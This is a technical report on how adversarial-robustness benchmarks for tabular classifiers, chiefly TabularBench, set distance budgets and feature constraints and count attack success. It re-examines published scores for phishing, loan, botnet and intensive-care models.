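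For a row with $d$ features, $\|\delta\|_2$ can be up to $\sqrt{d}$ times $\|\delta\|_\infty$. On the 63 phishing features, an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.5 permits changes with an $\ell_2$ length of up to 3.97, nearly eight times what an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5 permits. Two papers that both report results "at $\epsilon = 0.5$" can therefore describe very different attackers. The TabularBench software supports both distances, and its published results use $\ell_2$.

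### What a distance of 0.5 allows

The meaning of 0.5 depends on the units, which the TabularBench paper doesn't give. The features are almost certainly scaled first, because in raw units a limit of 0.5 would forbid adding even one ampersand or network packet, and the attack could hardly succeed as often as it does. Most likely, each feature is scaled so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1, because the team's 2021 paper assumes this scale. The main alternative, dividing each feature by its standard deviation, would usually make the limit much tighter, since a standard deviation is normally a small part of the range. The calculations below are this report's own and assume the 0-to-1 scale.

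An attacker can move one feature by half its range, or all $d$ features by $0.5/\sqrt{d}$ of their ranges each.

| Dataset | Features | Equal change in every feature, $\epsilon = 0.5$ | Equal change in every feature, $\epsilon = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | 28 | 9.4% of range | 94% |
| URL | 63 | 6.3% | 63% |
| WiDS | 186 | 3.7% | 37% |
| CTU | 756 | 1.8% | 18% |
| Malware | 24,222 | 0.3% | 3.2% |

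Fixed features raise these shares somewhat. The botnet attacker controls only 432 of the 756 features, and can move each of those by 2.4%.

Small changes to many features can do more damage than one large change. If a model adds up its features, moving one of them by 0.5 shifts its score by 0.5. Moving 25 of them by 0.1 each is the same $L_2$ distance but shifts the score by 2.5. The low percentages for CTU and Malware therefore mean that the same $\epsilon$ stands for a different kind of attack on each dataset, but they don't by themselves mean that the limit is stricter for those two.

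Scaling by range also makes the budget depend on extreme values. If the longest address in the data has 200 characters, a budget of half the range lets the attacker lengthen each address by about 100 characters. Adding a single 1,000-character address to the data raises that limit to about 500.

Whole-number features are harder to change. Changing a count that runs from 0 to 2 by one step uses the entire budget. Flipping a yes-or-no flag would exceed it, so flags like those in the malware data cannot change, even where the benchmark lists them as mutable.

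Attacks also can't change categories if the distance includes one-hot columns. Changing a loan's purpose from the first category to the second turns $(1,0,0)$ into $(0,1,0)$. Two columns change by 1 each, so the distance is $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, almost three times the limit. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* describes the same imbalance, in which a category change adds a large, fixed amount to the $\ell_2$ distance, while a change to a numerical feature can fool the model at a much smaller distance.

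The alternative is to measure the distance before encoding, with each category stored as a number. A switch between neighbouring codes then uses less of the attack budget than a switch from the first code to the last, although the order of the codes usually means nothing. With 11 categories spread evenly from 0 to 1, neighbours are 0.1 apart and the ends are 1 apart. An attacker with a budget of 0.5 could relabel a car loan as a holiday loan but perhaps not as a medical one, depending on how the categories were numbered.

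In the CAA paper, Simonetto and colleagues justify the $\ell_2$ distance partly on the grounds that it suits both numerical and categorical features. It can be calculated for both, but at $\epsilon = 0.5$ it either rules out category changes or assigns them an arbitrary size. This matters most on the loan data, where encoding the categories raises the number of columns to 47.

### TabularBench's budget experiment

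To see how much their results depend on these settings, Simonetto and colleagues reran CAA with different values of each one.

| Setting | Standard value | Other values |
|---|---|---|
| Distance $\epsilon$ | 0.5 | 0.25, 1, 5 |
| Gradient iterations (CAPGD) | 10 | 5, 20, 100 |
| Search generations (MOEVA) | 100 | 50, 200, 1,000 |

For each dataset and network design, the comparison was between the model defended by adversarial training alone and the most robust of those that combined adversarial training with artificial rows.

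On the phishing data, the combined defence remained robust when the attack got more gradient iterations or more search generations. It was also still more robust than adversarial training alone for VIME, RLN and TabTransformer. When $\epsilon$ rose, the combined defence did better than adversarial training alone for every architecture except STG. The largest reported gap was for TabNet at $\epsilon = 5$, where the model still detected more than 40% of phishing addresses with the combined defence and none with adversarial training alone.

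An $\epsilon$ of 5 is a very large budget for these data. The attacker may move 25 of the 63 features in the phishing data from one end of their range to the other, since $5^2 = 25$, as long as the result satisfies the rules. The test still makes sense for phishing, because a page remains fraudulent however much its address changes. On the loan data, this budget barely limits the attacker, because two rows with 28 scaled features can be at most $\sqrt{28} \approx 5.3$ apart.

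The grid also jumps from $\epsilon = 1$ to $\epsilon = 5$. A single flag can change once $\epsilon$ reaches 1, and a single one-hot category once it reaches 1.41. At 5, the attacker could change 25 flags or 12 categories. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the first category change from the effect of rewriting much of the row. Adding 1.5 and 2 to the grid would help separate them.

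Simonetto and colleagues present results for the other datasets only as plots in an appendix. For botnet traffic, however, the CAA paper describes a similar experiment on networks with ordinary training. Changing $\epsilon$ or adding gradient iterations had little effect, as one would expect from an attack that the rules had already blocked. Extra search had a large effect on two of the five networks. At 200 generations, RLN collapsed and VIME fell from just above 40% to below it. At 1,000 generations, both were at zero.

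RLN's score therefore fell from 94% to zero with no change in what the attacker was permitted to do. At the standard setting of 100 generations, MOEVA needed 98 seconds for RLN's botnet rows. If the time grows in proportion, 1,000 generations would take about 16 minutes, which is a short time to spend on finding so large an error. TabTransformer and STG held their scores throughout, so their 95.3% is much more believable than it was after 100 generations.

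### When more distance needs more search

The published plots vary one setting at a time, apparently with the others at their standard values. At $\epsilon = 5$ the attack therefore has to search a far larger region with the same 10 gradient iterations and 100 generations. Scores at this distance may overestimate robustness by more than scores at $\epsilon = 0.5$ do, and TabNet's 40% could be one such overestimate.

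In *TabAttackBench*, a comparison of attacks on tabular models, He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) found that an attack can succeed less often when $\epsilon$ is larger. They tested the basic iterative method (BIM), which takes repeated gradient steps from the original row, against a transformer network. On MiniBooNE, a set of particle-physics measurements, BIM's success rate climbed to 100% as $\epsilon$ grew, then dropped to about 40% at the largest value. On a breast-cancer dataset, it fell from about 35% to nearly zero. Every adversarial example within a smaller $\epsilon$ is also within a larger one, so the attack must have been stepping past them. The drops disappeared when they cut the step size from 0.2 to 0.05 and raised the number of iterations from 10 to 20.

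CAPGD has a similar weakness because its step size grows with $\epsilon$. If the attack scales each gradient to length one, the step at $\epsilon = 5$ starts at 10 and never falls below 0.31, even after five halvings. A step of 10 is far too large for features that run from 0 to 1. MOEVA can make up for some of this because it doesn't follow gradients, but the search budget should still increase with $\epsilon$.

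### Why a curve says more than a point

For each row, consider the shortest valid change that fools the model:

$$r(x) = \min\{\|\delta\| : x + \delta \models \Omega \ \text{ and the model misclassifies } x+\delta\}.$$

If $r(x)$ is set to 0 for rows that the model already gets wrong, robust accuracy at $\epsilon$ is the share of rows with $r(x) > \epsilon$. A curve of robust accuracy against $\epsilon$ shows how the distances $r(x)$ are distributed over the test set. A leaderboard that fixes $\epsilon = 0.5$ reports only one point on this curve, so it can't distinguish a model that fails at 0.6 from one that fails at 4.

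The two TabNets on the phishing data show why this matters. The best combined defence at the standard limit used rows generated by CTGAN and is presumably the one in the plot.

| $\epsilon$ | Adversarial training alone | With CTGAN rows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no attack) | 99.5% | 90.1% |
| 0.5 | 91.8% | 89.9% |
| 5 | 0% | above 40% |

The first model leads by 1.9 points at the leaderboard's setting but trails by more than 40 at the largest one, so the curves cross somewhere in between. Between 0 and 0.5, the first model's score already falls by 7.7 points, while the second's falls by 0.2. A reader who saw only the 0.5 column would choose the first model, even though its score is falling much faster and its precision shows that it raises far more false alarms.

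The choice of model still depends on how much the attacker can change. The result at $\epsilon = 5$ is the more useful of the two figures if phishers can register a new domain and rewrite the path, but it is irrelevant if they can only make slight changes to an address.

A curve also reveals faulty measurements. If accuracy rises with $\epsilon$, the attack has failed somewhere, as with BIM. A long flat stretch may mean that fixed features and rules protect the rows, but a weak attack or a model that labels everything as phishing would produce the same line. A common check on images is to raise $\epsilon$ until the attacker can replace the picture, at which point accuracy should collapse. This check is less conclusive on tables because the attacker can't change the fixed features, however large $\epsilon$ gets.

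### Budgets based on importance, cost and likelihood

Geometric distance treats every feature alike once the scaling is done. Three other proposals make some changes more expensive than others.

The earliest, by Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, is the LowProFool attack. It weights each change by how important the feature is:

$$d(\delta) = \|\delta \odot v\|_p^2,$$

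where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $v$ holds the size of each numerical feature's correlation with the label, ignoring its sign. The assumption is that an expert checks the important features first, so an attacker should alter the others. If income has a weight of 0.5 and the number of phone lines a weight of 0.05, then before squaring, moving the phone lines by 0.4 costs 0.02 and moving income by the same amount costs 0.2.

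This is a reasonable guess about where a loan officer looks, but correlation is a crude measure of attention. A feature with no correlation can change without adding to the distance, even if anyone would notice the new value. The weighting also doesn't cover categorical features, which Ballet and colleagues dropped. The CAA comparison mainly tested whether examples obeyed the relation rules, so LowProFool's poor result there is little evidence about whether its weighting matches what people notice.

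Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, consider what a change costs the attacker and what the attacker gains from it. A simple way to write such a budget uses a cost $c(x, x')$ for turning row $x$ into $x'$ and a gain $g(x)$ from fooling the model:

$$c(x, x') \le \text{budget} \qquad\text{or}\qquad g(x) - c(x, x') > 0.$$

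The first condition describes an attacker with limited money, and the second describes an attacker who acts only when the expected gain exceeds the cost. Suppose a new domain costs $10 and a longer path costs nothing. A phisher who expects $5 from a link will lengthen the path but keep the domain, while one who expects $500 will change both. The $\ell_2$ distance doesn't reflect these costs, since a longer path may use up most of the distance budget while a new domain uses very little.

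For fraud and security data, cost is probably the most meaningful budget, and the only one of the three expressed in units a defender can argue about. But somebody has to set the prices. TabularBench would need a separate price list for each dataset, and changing a price could change a ranking. For some features, such as a patient's blood pressure in the WiDS data, it is also unclear what an alteration would cost.

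The third approach asks whether the altered row looks like the rest of the data. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that learn to compress a row into a short vector and to rebuild the row from it. The attack works as follows:

1. Compress the original row into a vector $z$.
2. Add a small change $\delta$ to $z$ and rebuild a full row from $z + \delta$.
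3. Check how the classifier labels the rebuilt row.
4. Adjust $\delta$ by gradient descent to make the classifier wrong while keeping $\|\delta\|_2^2$ small, then repeat.

One entry of the short vector can influence many features, so income, debt and employment status tend to change together, as they do in real rows. The paper's main measure, the in-distribution success rate, measures how many adversarial examples remain statistically indistinguishable from the input data. Across six datasets and three model designs, the attack produced considerably fewer outliers than standard gradient attacks.

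Even with $\delta = 0$, the rebuilt row can differ from the original, so some of the change comes from compression errors rather than the attack. The approach also doesn't guarantee that rows satisfy exact rules. A network that predicts mortgage debt, card debt and total debt separately will rarely make them add up to the cent, and TabularBench would reject a row where they don't.

### How TabAttackBench scores imperceptibility

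He and colleagues put several of these ideas into one score. TabAttackBench ranks attacks, whereas TabularBench ranks models. It runs five attacks that researchers developed for images against four kinds of undefended model on 11 datasets, three of them with categories. It scales numerical features from 0 to 1 and one-hot encodes the categories. For every altered row, it calculates four quantities:

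| Measure | What it calculates |
|---|---|
| Proximity | $\ell_2$ distance from the original row |
| Sparsity | share of features that changed |
| Deviation | share of altered rows that count as outliers |
| Sensitivity | each change divided by that feature's standard deviation, then added up |

All four come from an earlier study by the same team, *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data (2024)*. That study also examined individual examples to see whether fixed features stayed unchanged, values were feasible, and related features remained consistent with each other.

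Deviation uses the Mahalanobis distance, $\sqrt{\delta^\top V^{-1} \delta}$, where the covariance matrix $V$ describes how the features vary together. Suppose two features each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. Raising both by 1 gives a Mahalanobis distance of 1.03, because the features normally rise together. Raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 gives 4.47. The $\ell_2$ distance is 1.41 in both cases.

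The final Imperceptibility Score is the equally weighted harmonic mean of the four measures, after each value $x$ is converted to $\ln(x+1)$. Lower is better. A harmonic mean stays close to its smallest value, and small values are the good ones here, so the score hides a deficiency in any one measure, although He and colleagues chose the harmonic mean to make such a deficiency show clearly. An attack with converted values of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.01 gets a harmonic mean of 0.038, while an attack with 0.1 on all four gets 0.1 and is rated more conspicuous. Something close to the first pattern occurs on the physics dataset Higgs, where the $\ell_\infty$ attacks turn most rows into outliers but have sensitivities of 0.03 or less. Taking the worst of the four values would have shown a deficiency more clearly.

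By this score, DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, was usually effective and hard to notice. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which also minimises the change, was just as hard to notice but often failed. The three $\ell_\infty$ attacks were effective but easy to notice.

Some of the distances behind these results are also too large for the stated budget. He and colleagues report using $\epsilon = 0.3$ for all three $\ell_\infty$ attacks. On the breast-cancer data, which have 30 features, that limit keeps every row within $0.3\sqrt{30} = 1.64$ of its original, but the reported average for projected gradient descent against the transformer is 2.11. On the census dataset Adult, with 105 columns, the maximum is 3.07 and one reported average is 4.42. The paper's appendix lists $\epsilon = 1$ as the best setting for that attack in both cases, which would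 explain the excess distances.

If so, the attacks had different budgets. For the breast-cancer transformer, the same appendix lists an $\epsilon$ of 0.1 for BIM, whose average distance was 0.34. He et al. attribute the sixfold gap in distance to the way projected gradient descent searches. A tenfold difference in $\epsilon$ would be a simpler explanation.

### Is the $\ell_2$ distance still a good choice?

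Simonetto and colleagues kept the $\ell_2$ distance because it is well established and nobody had validated or compared the alternatives. Using an established distance makes results easier to reproduce, but $\ell_2$ had not been validated either, since nobody had shown that it matches what people notice in a table.

TabAttackBench later answered part of the objection by calculating several measures on the same altered rows. The Carlini-Wagner attack keeps the $\ell_2$ distance small on every dataset, but only 2 to 9% of its altered rows are outliers on Electricity, compared with at least 67% on the breast-cancer data. A small $\ell_2$ distance is therefore not a reliable sign, across datasets, that an altered row looks ordinary. The comparison doesn't include LowProFool's weighting or attacker cost, however, and its imperceptibility scores involve no human judges. Testing whether loan officers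 or fraud analysts notice the altered rows would resolve more of the objection than adding another formula.

Human judgement matters only where a person looks at the row. Staff may check a loan application, but nobody reads 756 traffic statistics before a botnet connection goes through. For CTU, URL and Malware, it is better to ask how much money or effort the change takes and whether the phishing site, botnet or program still works.

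TabularBench's design allows other budgets. MOEVA and the final validity check accept any distance function, including one that has no gradient. CAPGD is harder to adapt because it needs a rule for bringing a row back within the limit. The $\ell_2$ rule shrinks the whole change in proportion, and the $\ell_\infty$ rule caps each feature's change at $\epsilon$, but a price list has no such simple rule. The leaderboard could run MOEVA alone under a cost budget, but the attack would be weaker. An easier first step would be to keep $\ell_2$ and publish, for each model, how many features the successful attacks changed and how many of the altered rows were outliers. The attack already produces the rows needed to calculate both figures.

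## Results obtained under different constraint settings

Feature rules exclude some of the altered rows an attacker could otherwise use within the distance limit and add no new ones, so a model's true robust accuracy with rules is at least as high as without them. TabularBench's scores seem to show the opposite. On the loan data, an ordinary TabTransformer scores 69.5% against the attack that ignores the rules (ADV) and 7.9% against the attack that respects them (ADV+CTR). On the botnet data, an ordinary TabNet scores 96.1% against ADV and 0.0% against ADV+CTR.

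The explanation is that both columns count only valid rows, so the many invalid rows from an attack that ignores the rules go down as failures. Write $R_{\text{all}}$ for the share of rows with no error anywhere within the distance limit, and $R_{\text{valid}}$ for the share with no error among the valid changes only. Then

$$R_{\text{all}} \le R_{\text{valid}} \le \min(\text{ADV},\ \text{ADV+CTR}).$$

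Both columns are upper bounds on $R_{\text{valid}}$, and ADV is usually the looser one because it comes from a worse search. The results would be contradictory only if ADV measured $R_{\text{all}}$.

### Evidence that ADV leaves out invalid rows

Simonetto and colleagues describe this way of counting for robust accuracy in general without naming the ADV column, but the published scores show that it applies to ADV too. If invalid rows counted as successes, an attack that ignores the constraints should lower accuracy at least as much as one that must satisfy them. Yet in the detailed results, ADV is lower than ADV+CTR for only six of the 270 models, and never by more than half a point (this reference's count).

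The loan data give the clearest evidence. For all 56 loan models other than the TabNets, the ADV score equals the clean score to three decimals. An attacker who could change a loan application without following any rules would surely fool at least one of those models on some row.

Twelve of the 14 TabNets score 0.1 points higher under the unaware attack than before it, which shouldn't happen, since the attack only changes rows that the model classifies correctly. One genuine loan that narrowly fails the validity check would explain the increase. The model would misclassify that loan, but the software would treat the row as invalid and count it as correct.

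So on the loan data, the ADV column is a copy of the clean scores. For adversarially trained loan models, Simonetto and colleagues report that ADV+CTR has a correlation of 0.76 with both ADV and clean accuracy. These are the same relation reported twice, and they give no information about attacks that ignore the rules. The botnet data have a similar problem, because ADV equals the clean score for all 30 models with ordinary training.

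### How the phishing ranking changes

The unaware attack does the most damage on the Phishing dataset, so the two columns are worth comparing there. The five networks shown had ordinary training and no artificial rows.

| Network | Clean (%) | ADV (%) | ADV rank | ADV+CTR (%) | ADV+CTR rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLN | 94.4 | 90.1 | 1 | 10.8 | 4 |
| TabTransformer | 93.6 | 82.5 | 2 | 8.9 | 5 |
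| STG | 93.3 | 59.6 | 3 | 58.0 | 1 |
| VIME | 92.5 | 53.3 | 4 | 49.5 | 2 |
| TabNet | 93.4 | 29.9 | 5 | 11.0 | 3 |

Six of the ten pairs of networks swap order between the ADV and ADV+CTR rankings. Someone choosing by ADV would deploy RLN over STG, but when the attacker respects the constraints, RLN catches about one phishing address in nine and STG catches more than half. The bottom three ADV+CTR scores are within 2.1 points, so their order could easily change with another sample. Sampling error is far too small to explain why STG and VIME overtake RLN and TabTransformer.

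The loan networks show the same pattern more clearly. STG has the lowest ADV score of the five ordinary networks, 66.4%, only because its clean score is the lowest. Under the aware attack, it scores highest at 53.6%, and TabTransformer is second at 7.9%.

With adversarial training, the ADV and ADV+CTR columns for the phishing dataset nearly agree. Both rank the models in the order TabNet, STG, VIME, TabTransformer and RLN, and their scores differ by at most 2.9 points. The columns also agree for some undefended networks. RLN trained with extra rows from GOGGLE, a generator that models the relations between features as a graph, scores 3.9% in both. Adding those rows lowers RLN's score from 90.1% to 3.9% in the ADV column and from 10.8% to 3.9% in the ADV+CTR column. ADV therefore overstates RLN's robustness by 79 points without the extra rows and not at all with them, so no correction factor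 would convert one column into the other.

Simonetto and colleagues conclude that, under ordinary training, a model's robustness to an attack that ignores the constraints is unrelated to its robustness to one that obeys them. That is a little too strong, because they report a correlation of 0.62 for the intensive-care data. Their advice not to judge robustness only by the attack that ignores the constraints still holds.

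### Three meanings of "unconstrained"

A paper that reports robustness "without constraints" may mean any of three things.

| Setting | Effect on the score | What the score bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Rules exist, the attack ignores them, and invalid rows count as successes | lowers it | $R_{\text{all}}$ from above; it may be higher or lower than $R_{\text{valid}}$ |
| Rules exist, the attack ignores them, and invalid rows count as failures | raises it | $R_{\text{valid}}$ from above, often very loosely |
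| Nobody has written any rules for the dataset | lowers it, or leaves it unchanged, if real rules are missing | robustness over every row within the distance limit |

Robust accuracy can depend entirely on whether invalid rows count as successful attacks. In the 2021 botnet test, a gradient attack fooled the detector on every row, but none of the altered rows was valid. The detector's robust accuracy is therefore zero if invalid rows count as successes and equal to its clean accuracy if they count as failures.

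The effect of missing rules is easy to misread because adding a rule can raise the measured score in two ways. It removes permitted rows, which can raise true robustness, and it makes the search harder, which can raise the measured score without improving true robustness. The second effect can be large, as it is on the botnet data. CAPGD reduces VIME's accuracy to zero when only the packet-size limits apply, but finds no successful attacks under the full set of rules. A long enough MOEVA search also reduces VIME's accuracy to zero with every rule in force, so the whole difference came from CAPGD's failure to find attacks that exist.

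Attacks also ignore rules to different degrees. In the 2024 CAA paper, Simonetto and colleagues list eight groups of earlier tabular attacks that can't handle relations between features. Four of them, including BF*, can handle categories and whole numbers, unlike LowProFool. BF* would therefore never produce a URL with 2.5 ampersands, but it could still produce one with a hostname longer than the URL itself. Scores from BF* and LowProFool may both be labelled "unconstrained" even though the two attacks break different rules.

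### What the attacker knows

True robust accuracy depends on the model, the data and the permitted rows, not on the attacker. The attacker's knowledge affects only which of the model's errors an attack will find. Accuracy measured against a poorly informed attacker is therefore a loose upper bound on true robust accuracy, but it can still be the right measure for a defender who is sure that attackers will stay poorly informed.

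The 2023 version of the CAA work, by Simonetto and colleagues, sets out ten threat models of this kind. Each of five levels of access, A to E, has one variant in which the attacker knows the rules and one in which they don't. At levels C, D and E, the attacker trains a substitute network, attacks that instead of the target, and then submits the resulting rows to the target. The table gives robust accuracy for an RLN with ordinary training, which scores 94.4% on clean phishing data and 68.1% on clean loan data.

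| Attacker's access | Phishing, knows the rules (%) | Phishing, doesn't (%) | Loans, knows the rules (%) | Loans, doesn't (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the network itself | 12.3 | 22.4 | 0.1 | 54.2 |
| B: queries to the network | 23.6 | not reported | 0.6 | not reported |
| C: all the training data | 39.7 | 43.1 | 18.5 | 67.3 |
| D: a tenth of the training data | 53.3 | 58.9 | 30.9 | 67.9 |
| E: other data from the same distribution | 51.8 | 53.0 | 23.1 | 68.0 |

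On the loan data, knowing the constraints helps an attacker more than having access to the target network. An attacker who knows the constraints but has only a substitute network reduces RLN's accuracy to 18.5%, compared with 54.2% for an attacker who has the real network but doesn't know the constraints. The pattern is the same for TabTransformer (23.1% versus 67.1%) and VIME (28.2% versus 65.5%).

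The result is reversed on the phishing data, where the attacker with the network but not the rules is stronger. That attacker lowers RLN's score to 22.4%, while the attacker with the rules and a substitute for the network lowers it only to 39.7%. For VIME, the scores are 49.9% and 84.0%, respectively.

The phishing results of Simonetto and colleagues don't support their conclusion that the attacker "absolutely needs domain knowledge" on all their datasets. With full access to the network, a phishing attacker who doesn't know the rules does 10.1 points worse against RLN than one who does, 4.3 points worse against TabTransformer and 0.7 points worse against VIME. In some of the transfer tests, the attacker who doesn't know the rules does slightly better.

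The likely reason is the type of rule. The phishing rules include no equations, and an address that satisfies them by a wide margin will still do so after most small edits. On the loan data, changing the loan amount alone breaks the instalment formula. When MOEVA, the genetic search, attacks RLN alone, giving it the rules changes its phishing result from 24.3% to 23.6%, but its loan result from 54.2% to 0.6%.

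Botnet traffic can't settle the question. No transferred row fooled any of the three detectors, with or without the rules.

Several details limit what one can take from these results:

- The query attacker has two descriptions. One passage gives it only the model's yes-or-no answer, and another gives it the raw scores. MOEVA, which Simonetto and colleagues use for this test, needs the model's probabilities, so the results don't cover an attacker who sees only decisions.
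- It isn't clear which rules the ignorant attacker lacks. One passage assumes that anyone with the data knows the features' types and ranges. Another says that this attacker doesn't know the ranges or which features are fixed.
- The transfer scores are averages over two substitute networks and five runs. For RLN on phishing, with all the training data and the rules, individual results run from 16.9% to 63.0%. An attacker who happened to pick the better substitute would do almost as well as one who had the real network.
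- Different levels of access sometimes come with different budgets. On the botnet data, RLN keeps 94.0% against the attacker who has the whole network. A separate test gives the query attacker 200 generations of 200 children, four times the usual number of queries, and RLN falls to 1.0%. Anyone who holds the network can also query it, so the gap comes from the longer search and not from the kind of access.

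Adversarial training prevents most of the harm from transferred rows. When the transfer attacker has all the training data and the rules, the three defended phishing networks still score 86% to 90%, a few points below their clean scores. VIME on the loan data is the exception, falling from 65.4% to 38.1%.

### Training on rows that break the rules

Constraints matter to defenders as well as attackers, because adversarial training needs many adversarial examples, and those that ignore the constraints take the least computation to generate. Experiments are needed to determine whether training on such examples protects a model against attacks that satisfy the constraints.

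In the 2023 experiments, Simonetto and colleagues trained their defended networks on gradient-based adversarial examples that ignored the constraints, then attacked the networks with CAA, which follows them.

| Dataset, network | Ordinary training (%) | Trained on rule-breaking examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| URL, RLN | 12.3 | 56.2 |
| URL, TabTransformer | 8.8 | 56.7 |
| URL, VIME | 49.2 | 69.7 |
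| LCLD, RLN | 0.1 | 66.1 |
| LCLD, TabTransformer | 13.5 | 70.8 |
| LCLD, VIME | 6.6 | 14.7 |
| CTU, VIME | 40.8 | 94.0 |

The training clearly helps. Simonetto and colleagues also call rule-breaking examples "sufficient" for tabular models, but the experiment can't show this because it has no network trained on valid examples for comparison. Training on valid examples might have raised the phishing networks well above 57%, or much improved VIME on the loan data, where it still loses more than three quarters of its correct answers. It might also have made no difference. The changes used in training were also small, with a limit of 4/255 (about 0.016) compared with 0.5 for the attack, although the two limits may use different distances.

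An earlier study by Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), *On the Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether hardening a model with unrealistic examples protects it against realistic attacks in text classification, botnet detection and malware detection. Depending on the task, unrealistic examples either protected a model as well as realistic ones did or helped only a little. Some of the realistic attacks altered the actual object, such as a program, and recomputed its features. Simonetto and colleagues cite the study for the point that such attacks are resource-intensive, and for the suggestion that attacks on the features are a good substitute if they satisfy the constraints.

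That makes it hard to accept that training on examples that violate the constraints is always a sufficient defence. It seems safer to treat such training as a first defence that takes little compute, and to test the trained model with an attack that satisfies the constraints.

### Two scores for one phishing detector

Two published scores for an RLN phishing detector with ordinary training differ by about 68 points, even though both are for an attacker who doesn't know the constraints. The 2023 CAA work reports 22.4% and TabularBench reports 90.1%, using two versions of the same attack suite from largely the same team.

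| Setting | 2023 CAA work (22.4%) | TabularBench (90.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Data | URL, a quarter held out for testing | same |
| Rows attacked | correctly classified phishing addresses | same |
| Clean accuracy on those addresses | 94.4% | 94.4% |
| AUC | 0.991 as printed, probably 0.984 | 0.984 |
| Distance limit | $\ell_2$, 0.5 | same |
| Invalid rows | count as failures | same |
| Validity check | total penalty exactly zero | tolerance that the user can set |
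| Methods in the suite | CPGD, CAPGD, MOEVA | CAPGD, MOEVA |
| Gradient search | 10 iterations, one start | 10 iterations, two starts |
| Genetic search | 100 generations of 100 children | same |
| Validity check between methods | yes | apparently not for this attacker |
| Runs | average of five | average of five |

The difference in AUC is probably due to a labelling error. The 2023 table gives RLN 0.991 on phishing and 0.984 on botnet traffic, and TabularBench gives the same two numbers the other way round. The AUCs for TabTransformer and VIME are swapped in the same way, and match to three decimals. The scores against the aware attack are also close, at 12.3% and 10.8%. Most likely, both papers report attacks on the same trained network.

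The remaining factor is the attack. The 2023 paper also reports each method's results when run alone without the constraints, and those results suggest where the 90.1% comes from.

| Phishing network | CAPGD alone, 2023 (%) | MOEVA alone, 2023 (%) | Whole suite, 2023 (%) | TabularBench ADV (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLN, ordinary training | 89.6 | 24.3 | 22.4 | 90.1 |
| TabTransformer, ordinary training | 80.8 | 18.4 | 13.1 | 82.5 |
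| RLN, adversarial training | 81.7 | 56.0 | 55.9 | 56.6 |
| TabTransformer, adversarial training | 81.3 | 57.1 | 57.0 | 57.8 |

TabularBench's score is close to that of the gradient method alone for the undefended networks, and close to that of the genetic search for the defended ones.

A missing validity check would produce this result. In the 2023 pseudocode, the suite checks the validity of each result after every method, so a row on which CAPGD has produced an invalid example goes on to MOEVA. If TabularBench's unaware version checks only whether the model was wrong, it stops once CAPGD has fooled the network with an invalid row, and the final count then rejects that row. This would happen on nearly every row with an undefended network, but less often with a defended one, because CAPGD fools it less often and more rows reach MOEVA. Only the code could confirm this explanation, but it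 also fits the loan data, where the 2023 suite lowered RLN to 54.2% without the rules and TabularBench's attack left it at its clean score.

The 2023 attacker doesn't know the rules, but it learns whether a row broke them and can then try another method. A real attacker might learn this too if a system visibly rejected malformed input.

If both papers attacked the same network and their validity checks agree, the four scores (90.1%, 22.4%, 12.3% and 10.8%) are all upper bounds on that network's robust accuracy. The true value is therefore at most the lowest score, 10.8%, give or take sampling error. The 90.1% is also a valid bound, but it adds no information. This holds even though the attackers knew different things, because a valid row that the network misclassifies is an error however the attacker found it.

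If they were two separately trained networks, we could conclude only that one has a true score of at most 12.3% and the other at most 10.8%, so either could be the more robust. The gap between 22.4% and 90.1% would still not be evidence that the second network is more robust, because an attack that took the rules into account broke it almost completely.

Two papers can report incompatible results for an attack of the same name. In the 2023 paper, CPGD with knowledge of the constraints lowers the score of an ordinary phishing TabTransformer from 93.6% to 21.8%. In the 2024 paper, Simonetto and colleagues report 91.9% under CPGD for a network with the same clean score and the same distance limit. Both papers give the same formula for the step size, which covers only about a ninth of the permitted distance in ten iterations. Steps that small are unlikely to have lowered the score to 21.8%, so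 the 2023 run probably used larger steps than the formula gives. In the 2023 paper, Simonetto and colleagues mention that they kept the default parameters of TorchAttacks, a standard attack library.

This also affects how the attacks rank. In the 2024 paper, CAPGD easily beats CPGD. In the 2023 version, four of the six undefended phishing and loan networks scored lower under CPGD than under CAPGD, including RLN on loans, which scored 1.9% under CPGD and 26.5% under CAPGD.

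## What the rankings say about models and defences

Simonetto and colleagues published scores detailed enough to check most of their claims about network designs, adversarial training and artificial rows. The scores don't support several of these claims.

### The networks and the artificial rows

The benchmark's five network designs come from a survey of tabular deep learning and date from 2018 to 2021.

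| Network | Year | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| RLN | 2018 | learns how strongly to penalise its weights, which leaves very few of them active |
| STG | 2020 | puts a random gate on each feature and learns which gates to keep open |
| TabTransformer | 2020 | uses attention to represent each category in the context of the row's other categories |
| VIME | 2020 | first learns to restore values that someone has scrambled, then learns the task |
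| TabNet | 2021 | works in steps, and at each step uses attention to choose which features to look at |

Five generators produce artificial rows. WGAN trains a generator against a second network that learns to detect artificial rows, and was not designed for tables. TableGAN adds a classifier that checks whether a row's label fits its features. CTGAN generates rows for a chosen category, so that rare categories appear often enough. TVAE compresses rows and rebuilds them, and GOGGLE learns a graph of which features depend on which. Simonetto and colleagues used each to make 100 artificial rows for every real one, or 1.14 million for the phishing data. The sixth method, Cutmix, combines two real rows of the same class without a generator, taking a random half of the features from each. A loan made this way could have one borrower's amount and another's instalment, which would break the instalment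 formula.

Training pairs each batch of real rows with an equally large batch of artificial ones. In adversarial training, the attack then runs on a random half of each. A network trained with artificial rows sees twice as many rows per step as one trained without them, and the larger number of rows alone could account for some of the difference between the two.

### Adversarial training usually works

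The table gives robust accuracy in per cent without artificial rows, first with ordinary and then with adversarial training. It leaves out the malware data, where no network loses much accuracy.

| Network | Botnet (CTU) | Loans (LCLD) | Phishing (URL) | Intensive care (WiDS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 95.3 → 95.3 | 7.9 → 70.3 | 8.9 → 56.7 | 45.9 → 65.1 |
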